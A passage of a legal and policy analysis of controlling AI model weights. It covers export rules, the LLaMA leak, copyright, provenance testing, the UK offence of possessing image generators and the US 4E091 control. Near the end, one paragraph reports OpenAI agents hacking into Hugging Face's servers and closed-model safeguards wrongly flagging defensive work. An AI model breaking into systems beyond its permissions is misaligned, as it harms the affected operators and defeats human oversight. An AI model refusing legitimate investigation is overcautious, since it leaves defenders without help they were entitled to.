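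Most of the present test for whether material is published is in the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 734.7 Published*. Posting an unclassified file on an open website where anyone may copy it and pass it on counts as publishing it, as does putting it in a public library or handing it out at an open conference. Sending a manuscript or a computer-readable dataset to a journal's reviewers also counts, if the researcher intends it to become public on acceptance.

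The publisher does not need the government's approval first. The test also has no requirement about who publishes, which matters for leaks. The later US control on closed model weights did not cover open-weight models because of this exclusion.

Under the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *§ 742.15 Encryption items*, publicly available encryption source code is outside the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), even if its owner charges a royalty on commercial products made with it. If the code uses non-standard cryptography, the publisher must also email BIS and another government office a copy or its web address. Object code is also outside the EAR if the matching source code meets these conditions.

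Containing public code does not exempt a private product from export controls. BIS's *Encryption items not subject to the EAR* treats such a product as a new item, which its maker must assess as a whole. By the same reasoning, a company that further trained an open-weight model in private could not treat the new weights as published just because the original weights were.

A note to the regulations still treats print and electronic media differently. According to BIS, printed encryption source code is not subject to the EAR, but the same code on a disk is. The distinction now matters mainly for code that its owner has not made public. Read literally, the note lets a company mail a printout of secret encryption code to a customer abroad but not email the file.

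Printing would be much less useful for model weights. A trillion 16-bit weights, printed at four characters per weight and 3,000 characters per page, would fill more than a billion pages. Turning Karn's book into his disk would take a few hours, but doing the same for that many pages would be an enormous industrial project. The difference between print and disk would therefore matter for a large model.

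### Military technical data

The ITAR also leave public information uncontrolled, but they are stricter about how it becomes public. The Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 120.34* lists the accepted routes, including bookshops, libraries, patents and open conferences in the United States. It does not list websites, but it accepts public release "in any form" only after the responsible government agency has approved it. An engineer can therefore make technology controlled by the EAR count as published by posting it online, but generally needs approval before posting military technical data. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Licenses for the Export of Technical Data and Classified Defense Articles* exempts approved data from licensing even if nobody publishes it.

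*International Traffic in Arms* (2015), a State Department proposed rule, would have stated that every route to publication requires authorisation, which the department maintained was already the law. Data posted without permission would remain controlled. A person who passed it on would break the rules only if they knew that the original release was unauthorised, but officials could create that knowledge by sending them a notice. Two people could then hold identical files from the same website, and only the one who had received a notice would be forbidden to share theirs. The current definition does not contain the proposed paragraph.

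### Gun files that were already online

The main test of these rules on the internet began in 2013, when Defense Distributed, a Texas company, posted files for making a plastic pistol with a 3D printer. The State Department told the company to remove them because they might be technical data under the ITAR. The company complied, but other websites kept copies. In 2015, Defense Distributed sued the department.

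In 2016 the Fifth Circuit refused, 2–1, to let the company publish while the case continued. The majority reasoned that any files posted in the meantime would stay online for ever, even if the government eventually won. It treated this permanence as a reason to keep the restriction, at least for files not yet posted, although copies that nobody can recall may also seem to make a restriction futile. It did not decide whether the files were protected speech.

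The State Department settled in 2018 and agreed to allow publication. Several states sued to stop it, and Robert Lasnik, a federal judge in Seattle, blocked the change. The government pointed out that some of the files were already online. Lasnik answered that posting a file on an open website could still do harm, even if a skilled searcher could already find it in a remote part of the internet. This is a good argument when the existing copies are obscure, but it would be weak if the file were already on a popular site.

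The government then moved the files to the EAR, where the ordinary exclusion would have released them from control once somebody posted them. The new rule therefore made an exception for software or technology used to produce a gun, or its frame or receiver, which remains subject to the EAR if posted online in a form ready for a 3D printer or similar machine. An injunction kept such files under the ITAR until 26 May 2021, according to the Federal Register (2021). The exception resembles the distinction in Karn's case because it covers a file that a machine can use directly but not a printed drawing of the same part.

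### Whether weights are speech

In 2024 a group led by the Center for Democracy and Technology and Mozilla warned the government that export controls on publishing weights might violate the First Amendment. Rozenshtein (2024) disagreed in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*. Programmers can read source code, but even a skilled engineer can't read the billions of numbers that make up a model's weights, which people mostly use to make a computer do something. On this view weights resemble object code, which the Ninth Circuit declined to protect.

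Mark and Scher reach the same conclusion by comparing a model to a skyscraper, whose plans have both functional and expressive parts. They expect courts to protect training algorithms, which engineers write and discuss, but not weights, which nobody discusses parameter by parameter.

One reply is that weights are scientific data. Researchers who study a model's internals need its weights to check one another's claims, and a prose description can't replace them. They need software to interpret the weights, just as seismologists need software to interpret seismograph readings. Rozenshtein answers that weights are still used primarily to run the model. But primary use can't be the whole test, because most people who use encryption source code also compile it without reading it.

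A stronger reply depends on what the model produces. Nobody can read a video game's object code either, yet Rozenshtein accepts that the government could not ban the game's sale, because a ban would violate players' rights. Since a language model's function is to produce language, critics argue that its function cannot be separated from expression. Rozenshtein concedes that limits on sharing weights might violate users' rights if they prevented people from using a model, but thinks hosted access usually solves this. Hosted access is only a partial solution because a provider can withdraw a model or refuse certain questions, and the availability of novels in libraries would not justify a ban on selling them.

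This reply is a reason not to assume that weights have no protection at all. A restriction on them could still stand, because the government could argue, as it did against Karn, that it was restricting what the file can do.

Whether weights are speech matters most for content-based rules. A ban on publishing any weights that can help design a pathogen would apply even to a stranger who found the file online and had made no promises about it. If weights are speech, officials would be deciding in advance what that person may publish. Mark and Scher think a licensing system for model releases could survive even then, as an "administrative" prior restraint with procedural safeguards. But the government would have to defend the system against challenges from anyone who wanted to publish such a file.

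Rules on custody depend much less on the answer. The government can require a company to encrypt its weights and record who opens them without deciding what anyone may say. It can also enforce promises. In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), the Supreme Court held a former CIA officer to his agreement to submit his writings for review, although the government did not claim that his book contained secrets. A custody rule would lose much of this advantage if it barred a developer from publishing its own model.

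People who made no such promise are in a better position. In *Bartnicki v. Vopper* (2001), the Supreme Court protected a radio host who broadcast a phone call that somebody else had recorded illegally. But the call concerned a public dispute over teachers' pay, and a court might not give the same protection to someone who publishes a stolen file of weights.

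## Leaked model weights: LLaMA and after

The best-known leak of AI weights involved LLaMA, a family of four language models with 7 to 65 billion parameters that Meta released on 24 February 2023. Meta tried to choose who held copies. According to *Runaway LLaMA*, it offered the weights to researchers at institutions, government agencies and non-governmental organisations who asked for them and agreed to a noncommercial licence. CyberScoop reports that Meta approved applicants case by case.

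About a week later, somebody posted a BitTorrent link to the whole package on 4chan, an anonymous message board. Users soon put copies on GitHub and Hugging Face, and one asked Meta to add the torrent link to its LLaMA page on GitHub. A Meta spokesperson did not deny the leak and said that some people had "tried to circumvent the approval process", according to Boughedda. Not everyone who had the weights got them from the torrent. When a journalist asked a developer known as shawwn about downloading LLaMA from 4chan, shawwn answered that the files had come from Facebook. Copies from the two sources contained the same bits and differed only in what Skala calls Colour, which depends on where the bits came from.

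In June 2023, US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal asked Meta how it had assessed the risks of releasing LLaMA and what it had done to prevent abuse (Hawley and Blumenthal, 2023). They thought the company had barely vetted applicants for access, according to *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta* (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, 2023).

By then people had already built a lot on LLaMA. Within about a week of the leak, the programmer Georgi Gerganov had published software that ran a 4-bit version on a laptop. Stanford researchers trained the smallest model on 52,000 examples written by an OpenAI model, for under $600, and called the result Alpaca. The academics who built Vicuna, another derived model, wanted to respect Meta's licence, so they published only the difference between their weights and Meta's. Users had to add this difference to their own copy of LLaMA to get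 a working model, and the result was the same whether that copy was licensed or leaked.

Mistral AI had a similar leak in January 2024, when an anonymous user posted a model called Miqu on Hugging Face. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, said that an employee of an early customer had leaked a quantized (compressed) and watermarked copy of an old model, which Mistral had trained starting from Llama 2. Mensch did not demand its removal but suggested that the user might credit Mistral. Other users soon converted the file to 16 bits and merged it with other models.

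### What the licence, copyright and takedowns could reach

Meta's licence was a copy-based restriction, and it bound the researchers who had accepted it. Meta could have sued a researcher for passing the weights on if it had known who had done so. Putting a different watermark in each recipient's copy can help identify the source of a leak, because the watermark records in the bits where the copy came from. But the licence did not bind strangers who downloaded the torrent, because they had never agreed to it.

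Copyright would bind strangers too, since it restricts copying by anyone, and it would probably cover a 4-bit version as well. But it is unclear whether weights have copyright at all. US law protects "original works of authorship", and courts require a human author. Meta could argue that its engineers chose the architecture, the data and the training settings, much as a photographer chooses the lens and the light before a camera makes the picture. Opponents could argue that the engineers chose none of the 65 billion weights and could not have predicted them. The cost of training doesn't help Meta, because the Supreme Court held in *Feist v. Rural Telephone* (1991) that effort alone does not create copyright.

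Meta sent takedown notices over the leaked weights. In one notice, quoted by Vice, it called the posting of LLaMA on GitHub "a copyright infringement or improper/unauthorized use", so its claim did not rely on copyright alone. The repository went offline, and Clement Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, warned users not to upload the weights.

Takedown notices can work even when the copyright is doubtful. Under section 512 of the US Copyright Act, a website that promptly removes a file after a proper notice avoids liability for hosting it. The user who posted the file can object, and the site may then restore it unless the complainant goes to court. Most users do not object, so no court decides whether the copyright is valid. A notice is much less useful against BitTorrent, which has no central operator to receive it.

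### Whether a leak makes weights "published"

Leaked classified information stays classified, but most model weights are not classified, and the Export Administration Regulations have no equivalent rule for them. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, unclassified technology or software is published once it "has been made available to the public without restrictions upon its further dissemination". The current definition comes from the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revisions to Definitions in the Export Administration Regulations* (2016), which predates concern about model weights. The definition does not mention theft or unauthorised posting.

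There is a good case that a leak is enough to make weights "published" under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), because the test does not depend on who posts the file. The exceptions for encryption software and gun files do not cover stolen weights, and unlike the rules on military technical data, the EAR do not require official approval.

The argument that a leak publishes the weights is stronger than the case against, which relies on the words "without restrictions". Meta's licence forbade researchers to share the weights, and a thief cannot waive that. However, copyright forbids people to copy most books in a public library, and those books still count as published. The phrase therefore seems to be about whether the public can get the material freely, and anyone could get the LLaMA torrent. A court might still hesitate to let a thief remove an export control.

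Strangely, someone who posted stolen, controlled weights publicly would take them outside the regulations, even though emailing them to one buyer abroad would break export law. BIS could prevent this by adding a sentence about unauthorised postings.

Whether a leak counts as publication also determines whether export law restricts people who had no part in it. The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) forbid people to store, use or transfer an item subject to the EAR if they know it was exported illegally. If leaked weights remain subject to the EAR, a person who downloads them after reading about the theft could be breaking this rule. The rule does not apply if the leak counts as publication, whatever the person knows.

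Trade-secret law depends more on time. Under the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, information is a trade secret only if its owner takes reasonable measures to keep it secret and it has economic value because others do not generally know it and cannot readily find it by proper means. The statute does not specify how long a file must be online before it is "generally known". In *DVD Copy Control Association v. Bunner* (2004), a California appeals court lifted an order against publishing a program for unlocking DVDs. The court reasoned that an obscure or brief posting need not destroy a secret, but that this program had spread across the internet and had probably become generally known. By that standard, LLaMA's weights would have stopped being a secret very quickly.

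The person who stole a secret remains liable after it has spread, but a stranger is liable only for acquiring, using or disclosing it while it is still secret, and generally only if they knew or had reason to know that somebody had obtained it improperly. Someone who downloads leaked weights in the first hour, from a post boasting of the theft, is therefore more likely to be liable than someone who finds them on a popular website a year later. The weights may still count as a secret if the owner gets the file removed while few people have it.

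### How to recognise a copy

Any of these rules requires somebody to show that a suspect file is the restricted model. Hashes are enough to identify an exact copy. BitTorrent software checks every piece of a download against a hash, so everyone who completed the LLaMA torrent should have had the same files. British police use a similar method to find images of child sexual abuse. They keep a database of millions of known files, and a border officer can scan a phone for them in about 15 seconds, according to the government's factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*. The scan misses images that are not yet in the database. A hash search for weights would likewise miss any file not already listed, including a quantized copy of a known model.

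An inspector who has the weights of two models can test directly whether they were trained independently. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed, Kuditipudi and colleagues, 2025) describes a test based on the different random numbers from which separately trained models start. The test shuffles the hidden units of one model many times and measures how closely each shuffled version resembles the second model. If the models have separate origins, the original order should resemble the second model no more closely than the shuffled versions do. Across all 210 pairs among 21 open-weight models, the test correctly identified every related pair, even where one model had undergone extensive further training.

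That test assumes that nobody has tried to disguise the copy. The researchers designed another that matches up the hidden units of the two models before comparing them, so it still works if somebody has reordered the units. It could also identify which parts of Llama 3.1 8B Meta kept when it cut that model down to make Llama 3.2 3B. Unlike the first test, it does not have a guaranteed rate of false alarms.

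To compare weights, an inspector needs the suspect's file, which may require a search warrant. The test shows that two models share an origin, but not which came first or whether the developer had permission. It would normally classify a distilled model as independent.

If the suspect model runs on someone else's server, the inspector can only test its behaviour. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) describes a test that sends the same prompts to different models and checks whether the suspect's outputs agree with the original's more often than those of unrelated models do. Across more than 600 models, the test identified 80 to 90 percent of the derived models, and 90 to 95 percent of the models it flagged were derived from the original. The largest model tested had 4 billion parameters, about one seven-hundredth as many as Kimi K3, so the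 error rates may differ for the models that governments worry about most.

A positive result would also be less reliable in a search of a large website. Suppose a site hosts 100,000 models, of which 100 derive from a leaked one, and a test catches 85 percent of the derived models and wrongly flags 1 percent of the others. It would flag 85 models correctly and 999 wrongly. A behavioural test is therefore much better for deciding which models to inspect than for proving a case against somebody.

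### A ban on possession

Section 72 of the United Kingdom's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* makes it an offence to make, adapt, possess or supply a "CSA image-generator", with a maximum sentence of five years in prison. The Act defines this as a thing, including a program, electronic information or a service, that is "made or adapted for use for creating, or facilitating the creation of," images of child sexual abuse. Because the offence covers possession, it can apply to everyone who holds such a model.

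It was already illegal in Britain to make or possess child sexual abuse images, including AI-generated ones, but not to possess a model trained to make them. According to the government's factsheet, offenders adapt ordinary image models by training them on abuse images or on pictures of a particular child, and sell the results. The Internet Watch Foundation, a charity that finds and removes such material, discovered a webpage linking to models that reproduced the likenesses of 128 named victims.

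A holder need not have made the model, signed a licence or known the person who leaked it. People have a defence if they can prove that they did not know what the file was and had no reason to suspect it, or if they received it unasked and did not keep it for an unreasonable time. The Act also has defences for criminal investigations, the intelligence services and Ofcom, the communications regulator. A website's operator is not liable for a file that a user stored there if the operator did not know what the file was and removed it promptly on finding out.

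The definition depends on a model's purpose, so the offence is not a simple ban on an ability. The government says it will not criminalise ordinary AI developers, and a general image model that somebody could misuse is outside the definition unless somebody made or adapted it for that use. A file's history therefore matters, as it does under a copy-based rule. But every copy shares that history, so a leak to a thousand people would create a thousand possible offenders. A 4-bit version would still be covered, since quantizing a model does not change what it was made for. A merged model would be harder to classify, because the court would have to decide what the person who merged it had made it for. Somebody who offers such a model through a website commits the offence by supplying a service, even without handing over any weights. It is less clear whether a customer who only sends prompts "possesses"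 anything.

The same Act treats "nudification" tools, which produce fake intimate images, more leniently. According to Mondaq, it prohibits making and supplying them but not possessing them. Someone who downloads a leaked tool therefore does not commit an offence by keeping it, but may by passing it on.

The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* became law on 29 April 2026, but many of its offences did not take effect immediately, as Datalaw, a legal training provider, explains. Under the Act's commencement section, the offence of possessing an image-generator begins on a day that the government sets by regulation. The official text still marked the offence as "prospective" in late August 2026. In October, The Free Press Journal's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (2026) nevertheless described adapting or distributing such models as already illegal.

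According to The Indian Express' *UK to ban porn depicting strangulation, incest from November 6* (2026), England and Wales banned possession of some kinds of violent pornography from 6 November 2026, and the government advised that people had to delete existing files before that day because possession is a continuing act. The same reasoning suggests that a person who downloaded an image generator while it was legal would have to delete it before possessing it became an offence.

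A possession ban is easier to justify here than it would be for most leaked models. Almost nobody outside law enforcement and safety testing has a legitimate use for an image generator of this kind, so the ban does very little harm to honest people. A leaked general model would be useful to millions of people, and a court could not infer from possession alone what any of them wanted it for.

### Whether control after a leak is futile

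People who think it pointless to restrict weights that have already spread usually cite LLaMA. Meta had a licence, an approval process and lawyers, but anyone could get the files within about a week of the model's release. Its takedown notices removed some copies, but the torrent stayed up. In July 2023 Meta released Llama 2, a better model that most companies could use commercially, so even recovering every copy of the first LLaMA would have delayed public access to a model that good by less than five months.

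A delay of a few months can still be valuable if defenders use it. For example, if a model is unusually good at finding software flaws, a delay gives companies time to find and fix the same flaws. The restriction is worth little once a rival releases a comparable model.

LLaMA is also a poor guide to current leaks because of its size. At 4 bits, its smallest model takes up about 3.5 gigabytes and fits easily on a laptop. The NVIDIA version of Kimi K3 is more than 400 times larger, so most people would have to run it in a commercial data centre, which a government can regulate. This control weakens as people compress the model or distil it into smaller ones, and it does not help against a foreign state with its own data centres.

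Hosting rules can reduce access even to files that people can run at home. Ofcom plans to make certain services look for previously unknown abuse material as well as known files, with new duties expected from early 2027, according to the Society for Computers and Law's *Ofcom raises the bar on tackling child sexual abuse material*. Similar duties for weights would remove models from the places where most people look for them. A determined person would still find a torrent, but many people would not try. A possession offence would also give companies and universities a strong reason to delete their copies.

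How much reducing the number of users helps depends on the harm. If every user of an abuse-image model does some damage, halving the number of users prevents roughly half of it. If a single user could cause a pandemic, halving the number still helps, but the remaining users are likely to be the ones who ignore the law. The claim that restricting leaked weights is futile is therefore most persuasive for the catastrophic risks that people most often cite as a reason to control weights. That claim is also an argument for preventing leaks.

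Restrictions on copies already in circulation can also hurt defenders. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that when OpenAI agents hacked into Hugging Face's servers, Hugging Face used open-weight models to help investigate because the safeguards on leading closed models wrongly flagged its work as an attack. A rule that made honest companies delete capable models but left criminals with theirs would have made that investigation harder.

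### US policy on open weights since 2024

In a July 2024 report requested by President Biden's executive order of October 2023, NTIA advised the US government not to restrict open weights for the time being. NTIA compared the risks of open models with existing risks from closed models and other technology, and found too little evidence of extra danger to justify a ban. It also advised the government to collect evidence, set thresholds for concern and be ready to act if a model crossed them. The advice was therefore conditional on the models of 2024 and was not a general endorsement of open weights.

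President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, and his administration's AI Action Plan that July went further than NTIA by encouraging developers to release open models. But in August 2026, *Chinese GLM-5.2 steals the spotlight after Hugging Face breach* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that the government was considering a ban on open-weight AI. More than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA, had urged policymakers in July not to prohibit such models, according to CBS News. The signatories, who did not include Anthropic, accepted that open weights carry "real and distinct risks" but argued that defenders need models as capable as the ones attackers use.

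A ban on future releases would avoid the need to recall copies, but only for developers who obey US law. Moonshot AI and Zhipu, the Chinese company behind GLM-5.2, could keep posting weights from China. To keep Americans from obtaining those models, the government would also need rules on hosting or possession, and would face the same difficulties that Meta had with LLaMA.

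## The US export control on closed model weights, 2025–2026

NTIA's 2024 advice concerned openly released weights. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restricted closed weights in its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually known as the AI Diffusion Rule, which took effect on 13 January 2025, a week before President Biden left office. Most of the rule dealt with exports of advanced chips, but it also added category 4E091, for the weights of large closed models, to the Commerce Control List, which lists the items that BIS controls by type.

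The Trump administration announced in May 2025, just before the compliance date, that it would not enforce the rule, but 4E091 stayed in the regulations until November 2026. The text is still useful because BIS had to settle many questions that a general call to "control the weights" leaves open, including how to treat fine-tuned and distilled models.

### What the category covered

4E091 covered the weights of any AI model trained with 10^26 or more operations (individual multiplications and additions). The technical notes explain how to count them. In a simple network, each weight needs about 2 operations per item of training data to calculate the model's output and 4 more to calculate how to adjust the weight, so a model with N weights and D items of data takes about 6ND operations. A model with one trillion weights, all of them active for every token, would reach 10^26 after about 17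 trillion tokens. Fine-tuning and other later training counted towards the total, but collecting the data did not.

The control did not cover published weights, because the export rules had generally excluded published information since before the encryption disputes. BIS could have controlled published weights anyway, as it had gun files, but it judged that the benefits of open models outweighed their risks for the time being. Small research groups could use open models to study safety, and small companies had built translation software on them. BIS also knew of no open-weight model trained with 10^26 or more operations.

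A further exclusion raised the threshold as open models improved. A closed model was exempt if its training took fewer operations than somebody would need, using the most efficient published methods, to match the best open-weight model on a range of common benchmarks. The threshold was therefore the higher of 10^26 and this number, M. For example, if matching the best open model would take 5 × 10^25 operations, the threshold stayed at 10^26. If somebody then published a model that would take 3 × 10^26 to match, the threshold rose to that number. Better training methods could not lower M, so an exempt model would not lose its exemption.

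BIS reasoned that nobody has much incentive to steal a closed model when a better one is free. This is sensible, but the resulting rule makes a leak far more consequential. As argued in the last section, a leak probably counts as publication under the Export Administration Regulations. If so, a thief who posted the world's most powerful closed model would release that model from 4E091 and also raise the threshold for everybody else. If matching the stolen model took 5 × 10^26 operations, other developers could export any closed model trained with fewer. The conditions for approved data centres exempted only "intentional publication" of weights, but the exclusion in 4E091 did not mention intention.

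### Compute as a stand-in for content

4E091 was content-based in that it covered every unpublished copy of the weights, whoever held it. But it selected models only by the amount of computation used to train them. As written, it would have covered a model trained on weather records with 1.1 × 10^26 operations, but not one trained on virology papers with 0.9 × 10^26.

BIS defended compute as a "reasonable proxy" for performance. Research had shown that, for a given architecture, models trained with more compute generally perform better. Government experts expected models trained with more than 10^26 operations to make dangerous activities significantly easier. Below that level, companies already stored weights worldwide and foreign developers offered similar models, so BIS thought a control would be ineffective. It said it would consider better measures of performance as they became available.

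Compute also has practical advantages as a legal test. Developers set a compute budget before they start training, so they can tell in advance whether they will need a licence. Testers can check for dangerous abilities only once a model exists, and the result may depend on how hard they try. With a compute test, officials also don't have to decide how similar two models' answers must be to count as the same content.

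The main objection is that compute can be a poor guide to danger. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, made this point in September 2024 when he vetoed SB 1047, a state AI safety bill that used the same threshold of 10^26 operations. He argued that smaller, specialised models might be at least as dangerous as the large ones the bill covered.

BIS itself gave another reason for doubt when it noted that closed developers had private methods that let them get more ability from the same compute. The rule used benchmarks to find the best open model, but not to assess the model that somebody wanted to export. Suppose M is 2 × 10^26 operations. A closed model trained by better, secret methods with 1.5 × 10^26 operations might outperform every open model and still be exempt. A badly trained model that took 3 × 10^26 would need a licence even if it were worse than one that anyone could download.

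The file also does not show how much compute was used in training. An inspector can count the weights but cannot tell from them how much data the developer used, so whether the control applied to a file depended on the file's history, which Skala calls its Colour. If a stolen file had no records, the inspector would first have to identify the original model, perhaps with a test for copied weights, and then ask its developer for the training logs.

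The rule relied on a model's training history, which made some modified copies easy to classify. A 4-bit copy and a copy with its hidden units reordered have the same training behind them as the original, so neither would have escaped the control. The rule did not specify how to treat an average of two models. Adding up the training behind both would be the natural approach, but an exporter could argue that merging is not training.

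BIS also covered distillation, which a rule on weights would normally miss. If more than 10 percent of a model's training used unpublished data generated by a single other model, the operations used to generate that data counted towards the total. If the other model's weights were unpublished, the operations used to train it counted too. Suppose a developer uses only 10^24 operations to train a small model, half of them on private text from a closed model trained with 2 × 10^26. The small model's total would exceed 2 × 10^26, so it would need a licence unless the exclusion for models behind the best open one applied. The rule largely addresses the concern that distillation transfers ability, but it would also cover a small model that had gained nothing from the closed model but the ability to summarise emails. If the developer published the closed model's text before training on it, none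 of the closed model's operations would count.

### Where the weights could go

Exporting weights covered by 4E091 to any country required a licence. BIS would presume against granting one if the recipient had its headquarters outside the United States and 18 partners, such as Japan, Germany and Taiwan. This was stricter than its policy for chips, because a single diverted copy could spread a model across the world. A terrorist group that got the weights might have the model's full abilities permanently.

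The only licence exception for weights, Artificial Intelligence Authorization, let companies with headquarters in the United States or one of the 18 partners receive weights anywhere except Macau and the countries under a US arms embargo, including China. The companies had to store the weights in a facility that met detailed security standards, with dedicated machines, vetted staff and a yearly outside audit.

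One of these standards required the operator to limit the output rate of every interface through which someone might reach the weights. If the permitted rate would let a thief extract the whole file within six months, the interface had to be a narrow, carefully reviewed API. That threshold is about 127 kilobytes per second for a 2-terabyte file but only about 32 for a 4-bit copy of 0.5 terabytes, so compressing a model would have made the same connection more dangerous.

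These conditions attached to particular copies and buildings, even though the weights themselves defined the category. They applied only to exports, so a developer that kept its weights in the United States needed no licence, and 4E091 did not require it to meet the same standards. That is a weakness if theft is the main worry, since the original copy is usually in the United States.

The rule on deemed exports might also have forced American developers to get licences for many of their own foreign researchers, so BIS exempted permanent regular employees of companies with headquarters in the United States or a partner country. The exemption made the control bearable for developers, but it left open a well-known route for theft, through trusted employees with access.

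The control did not restrict hosted use. BIS wrote that controlling the physical location of weights would let people everywhere keep using the most advanced models through apps and APIs. A Brazilian company could therefore use a model on an American server without a licence under 4E091, but would probably be refused a licence to hold the weights.

### Weights made abroad and the warning to cloud firms

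The rule also covered models that no American had worked on. Foreign-made weights came under US export law if they met the 4E091 criteria and their developer had trained them on advanced chips subject to the Export Administration Regulations. If no exclusion applied, an Indian company that had trained a model with 2 × 10^26 operations on Nvidia chips in Mumbai would have needed the US government's permission to send the weights to a customer in Kenya, or even to another company in India, but not to publish them for everyone.

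The control still applied after later work on other chips, and BIS expressly included fine-tuned and quantized versions. BIS argued that foreign weights are as dangerous as American ones, and that nobody could reach 10^26 operations without advanced chips, most of which depend on US technology. Foreign governments could reasonably reply that a file containing no American code or data had become subject to American law because of the machine that produced it. BIS's claim to jurisdiction would also weaken as developers outside the United States obtained good chips made without US technology.

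When a foreign company's US subsidiary trains a model in a rented American data centre, the cloud firm can hand over the finished weights without exporting anything. The subsidiary might then send them to its parent abroad. BIS therefore added a "red flag", a warning sign that should make an exporter look more closely at a customer. It applied to cloud firms that helped train a 4E091 model for a company that was headquartered, or whose ultimate parent was headquartered, outside the United States and the 18 partners.

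The cloud firm could accept the work, but it had to ask whether the customer intended to export the model and, if so, apply for a licence or tell the customer to get one. Otherwise it risked liability for aiding an illegal export. The warning would have been useful where a customer was careless, but a customer planning to break the law could lie about the export.

### When a modified copy becomes a new model

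Companies often fine-tune open-weight models privately, which produces unpublished weights. Without some exception, a company that briefly fine-tuned a large open model might have needed a licence to send the result to its own office abroad.

4E091 therefore exempted models derived from published weights unless the extra training exceeded 2.5 × 10^25 operations or 25 percent of M, whichever was higher. (BIS's introduction to the rule gives the fixed figure as 2 × 10^25, but the regulation has 2.5 × 10^25.) Because 2.5 × 10^25 is a quarter of 10^26, the allowance was always a quarter of the current threshold for closed models. It depended on the best open model in the world, not the one the company had started from.

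The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines on general-purpose AI models use a different denominator. The EU's AI Act places duties on a model's "provider", such as documenting how the model works. Under the guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider itself if the modification uses more than one third of the original model's training compute. If the company cannot find out or estimate that figure, it uses one third of a fixed threshold instead, which is 10^25 for models that the Act treats as posing systemic risk and 10^23 for others. The Commission describes the test as indicative, which leaves some room for judgement.

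SB 1047 would have used fixed thresholds. It defined a "covered model" as one trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of more than $100 million. Fine-tuning a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost of more than $10 million, would have created a new covered model, and whoever did the fine-tuning would have been its developer. With less fine-tuning, the result would have been only a "covered model derivative", a term that also included exact copies and copies combined with other software.

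The California bill's definition of derivatives covered every copy of the weights, but its duties to protect copies from theft and to be able to shut them down applied only to copies the developer controlled. Open-source developers had feared that an earlier draft would make them responsible for shutting down models on strangers' computers, which is impossible. A developer would still have had to consider before release whether the model or its derivatives posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm.

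The three tests set different limits on further training of the same model. Suppose the best open-weight model took 2 × 10^26 operations to train, and M is also 2 × 10^26. A company trains the model further and keeps the new weights private. The limit under 4E091 is 25 percent of M, or 5 × 10^25. The EU limit is one third of the original's compute, or about 6.7 × 10^25. The California limit is 3 × 10^25, provided the cost condition is met. If a rented chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second and costs $2 an hour, that much training costs about $42 million, which meets the condition.

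| Extra training (operations) | 4E091 | EU guidelines | SB 1047 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 10^25 | Exempt | Company is not a provider | Derivative |
| 4 × 10^25 | Exempt | Company is not a provider | New covered model |
| 6 × 10^25 | Controlled | Company is not a provider | New covered model |
| 8 × 10^25 | Controlled | Company becomes a provider | New covered model |

The EU test is the most lenient in this case, but it can be the strictest when the original model is smaller. If the original took 3 × 10^25 operations to train and the company adds 2 × 10^25, the addition is two thirds of the original's compute, so the company becomes a provider under the EU test. SB 1047 would not apply, because the original was not a covered model. The new model would also be exempt from 4E091, because its total of 5 × 10^25 is below the threshold and the extra training is within the allowance.

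These tests serve somewhat different legal purposes, since the EU test determines who has duties, whereas 4E091 determined whether anyone needed a licence. But all three measure the size of a change by its compute, and a small amount of training can matter a great deal. A company might teach an open model to design pathogens by training it on private laboratory data with 10^24 operations, far below every limit in the example. Under 4E091 the new weights would be exempt even though the dangerous part was new and unpublished. BIS wanted to leave room for beneficial fine-tuning, but a compute limit cannot distinguish it from dangerous training.

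### Non-enforcement and removal

Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with the rule. Two days before the deadline, the Commerce Department announced in a press release that it planned to rescind and replace the rule, according to the law firm Pillsbury. Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary in charge of BIS, told enforcement officials not to enforce it in the meantime, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*.

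BIS objected that its own rule burdened industry, offended countries it had relegated to "second-tier" status, and stifled American innovation (Swanson, 2025, *BIS Reverses Course On AI Diffusion Rule*). These objections apply most to the limits on chips, which affected many more transactions than the weights control did. In January 2025 BIS had assessed that developers of the most advanced closed models held their weights closely, so few can have wanted to send copies to customers abroad. The weights control would therefore have burdened industry fairly little at first, but it would also have stopped few exports. Its main value would have been in the security standards for weights that American companies stored overseas.

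But the complaint about second-tier countries did apply to weights. A bank in Poland or India that wanted a leading closed model on its own servers, perhaps to keep customers' data at home, would have faced a presumption of denial, while a bank in Spain would not.

At the same time, BIS issued new warnings about training models for companies headquartered in China or other arms-embargoed countries. According to Mondaq, supplying advanced chips to cloud firms for this purpose raised a red flag about possible use in weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. A foreign company that trained a model capable of supporting such uses could be added to the Entity List, BIS's list of organisations that face special licence requirements. The warnings depended on who the customer was and how the model might be used, rather than on a compute threshold. These criteria are more closely related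 to the danger but much harder for a cloud firm to judge.

The text of 4E091 stayed in the regulations for another 18 months. A press release does not repeal a regulation, and companies had to decide for themselves how much risk to take, as Pillsbury notes. The government drafted a replacement on AI chip exports, but Tom's Hardware's *US gov't revokes controversial AI hardware export rule* reports that it withdrew the draft in March 2026.

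The control formally ended on 19 November 2026, under a rule mainly about the remote use of chips. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) lists 4E091 among the provisions that BIS removed. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) reports that BIS also removed the rule on foreign-made weights, Artificial Intelligence Authorization, and the scheme for approving data centres. BIS kept the worldwide reach of its rule on foreign-made advanced chips, according to Morrison Foerster.

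### What remains on the control list

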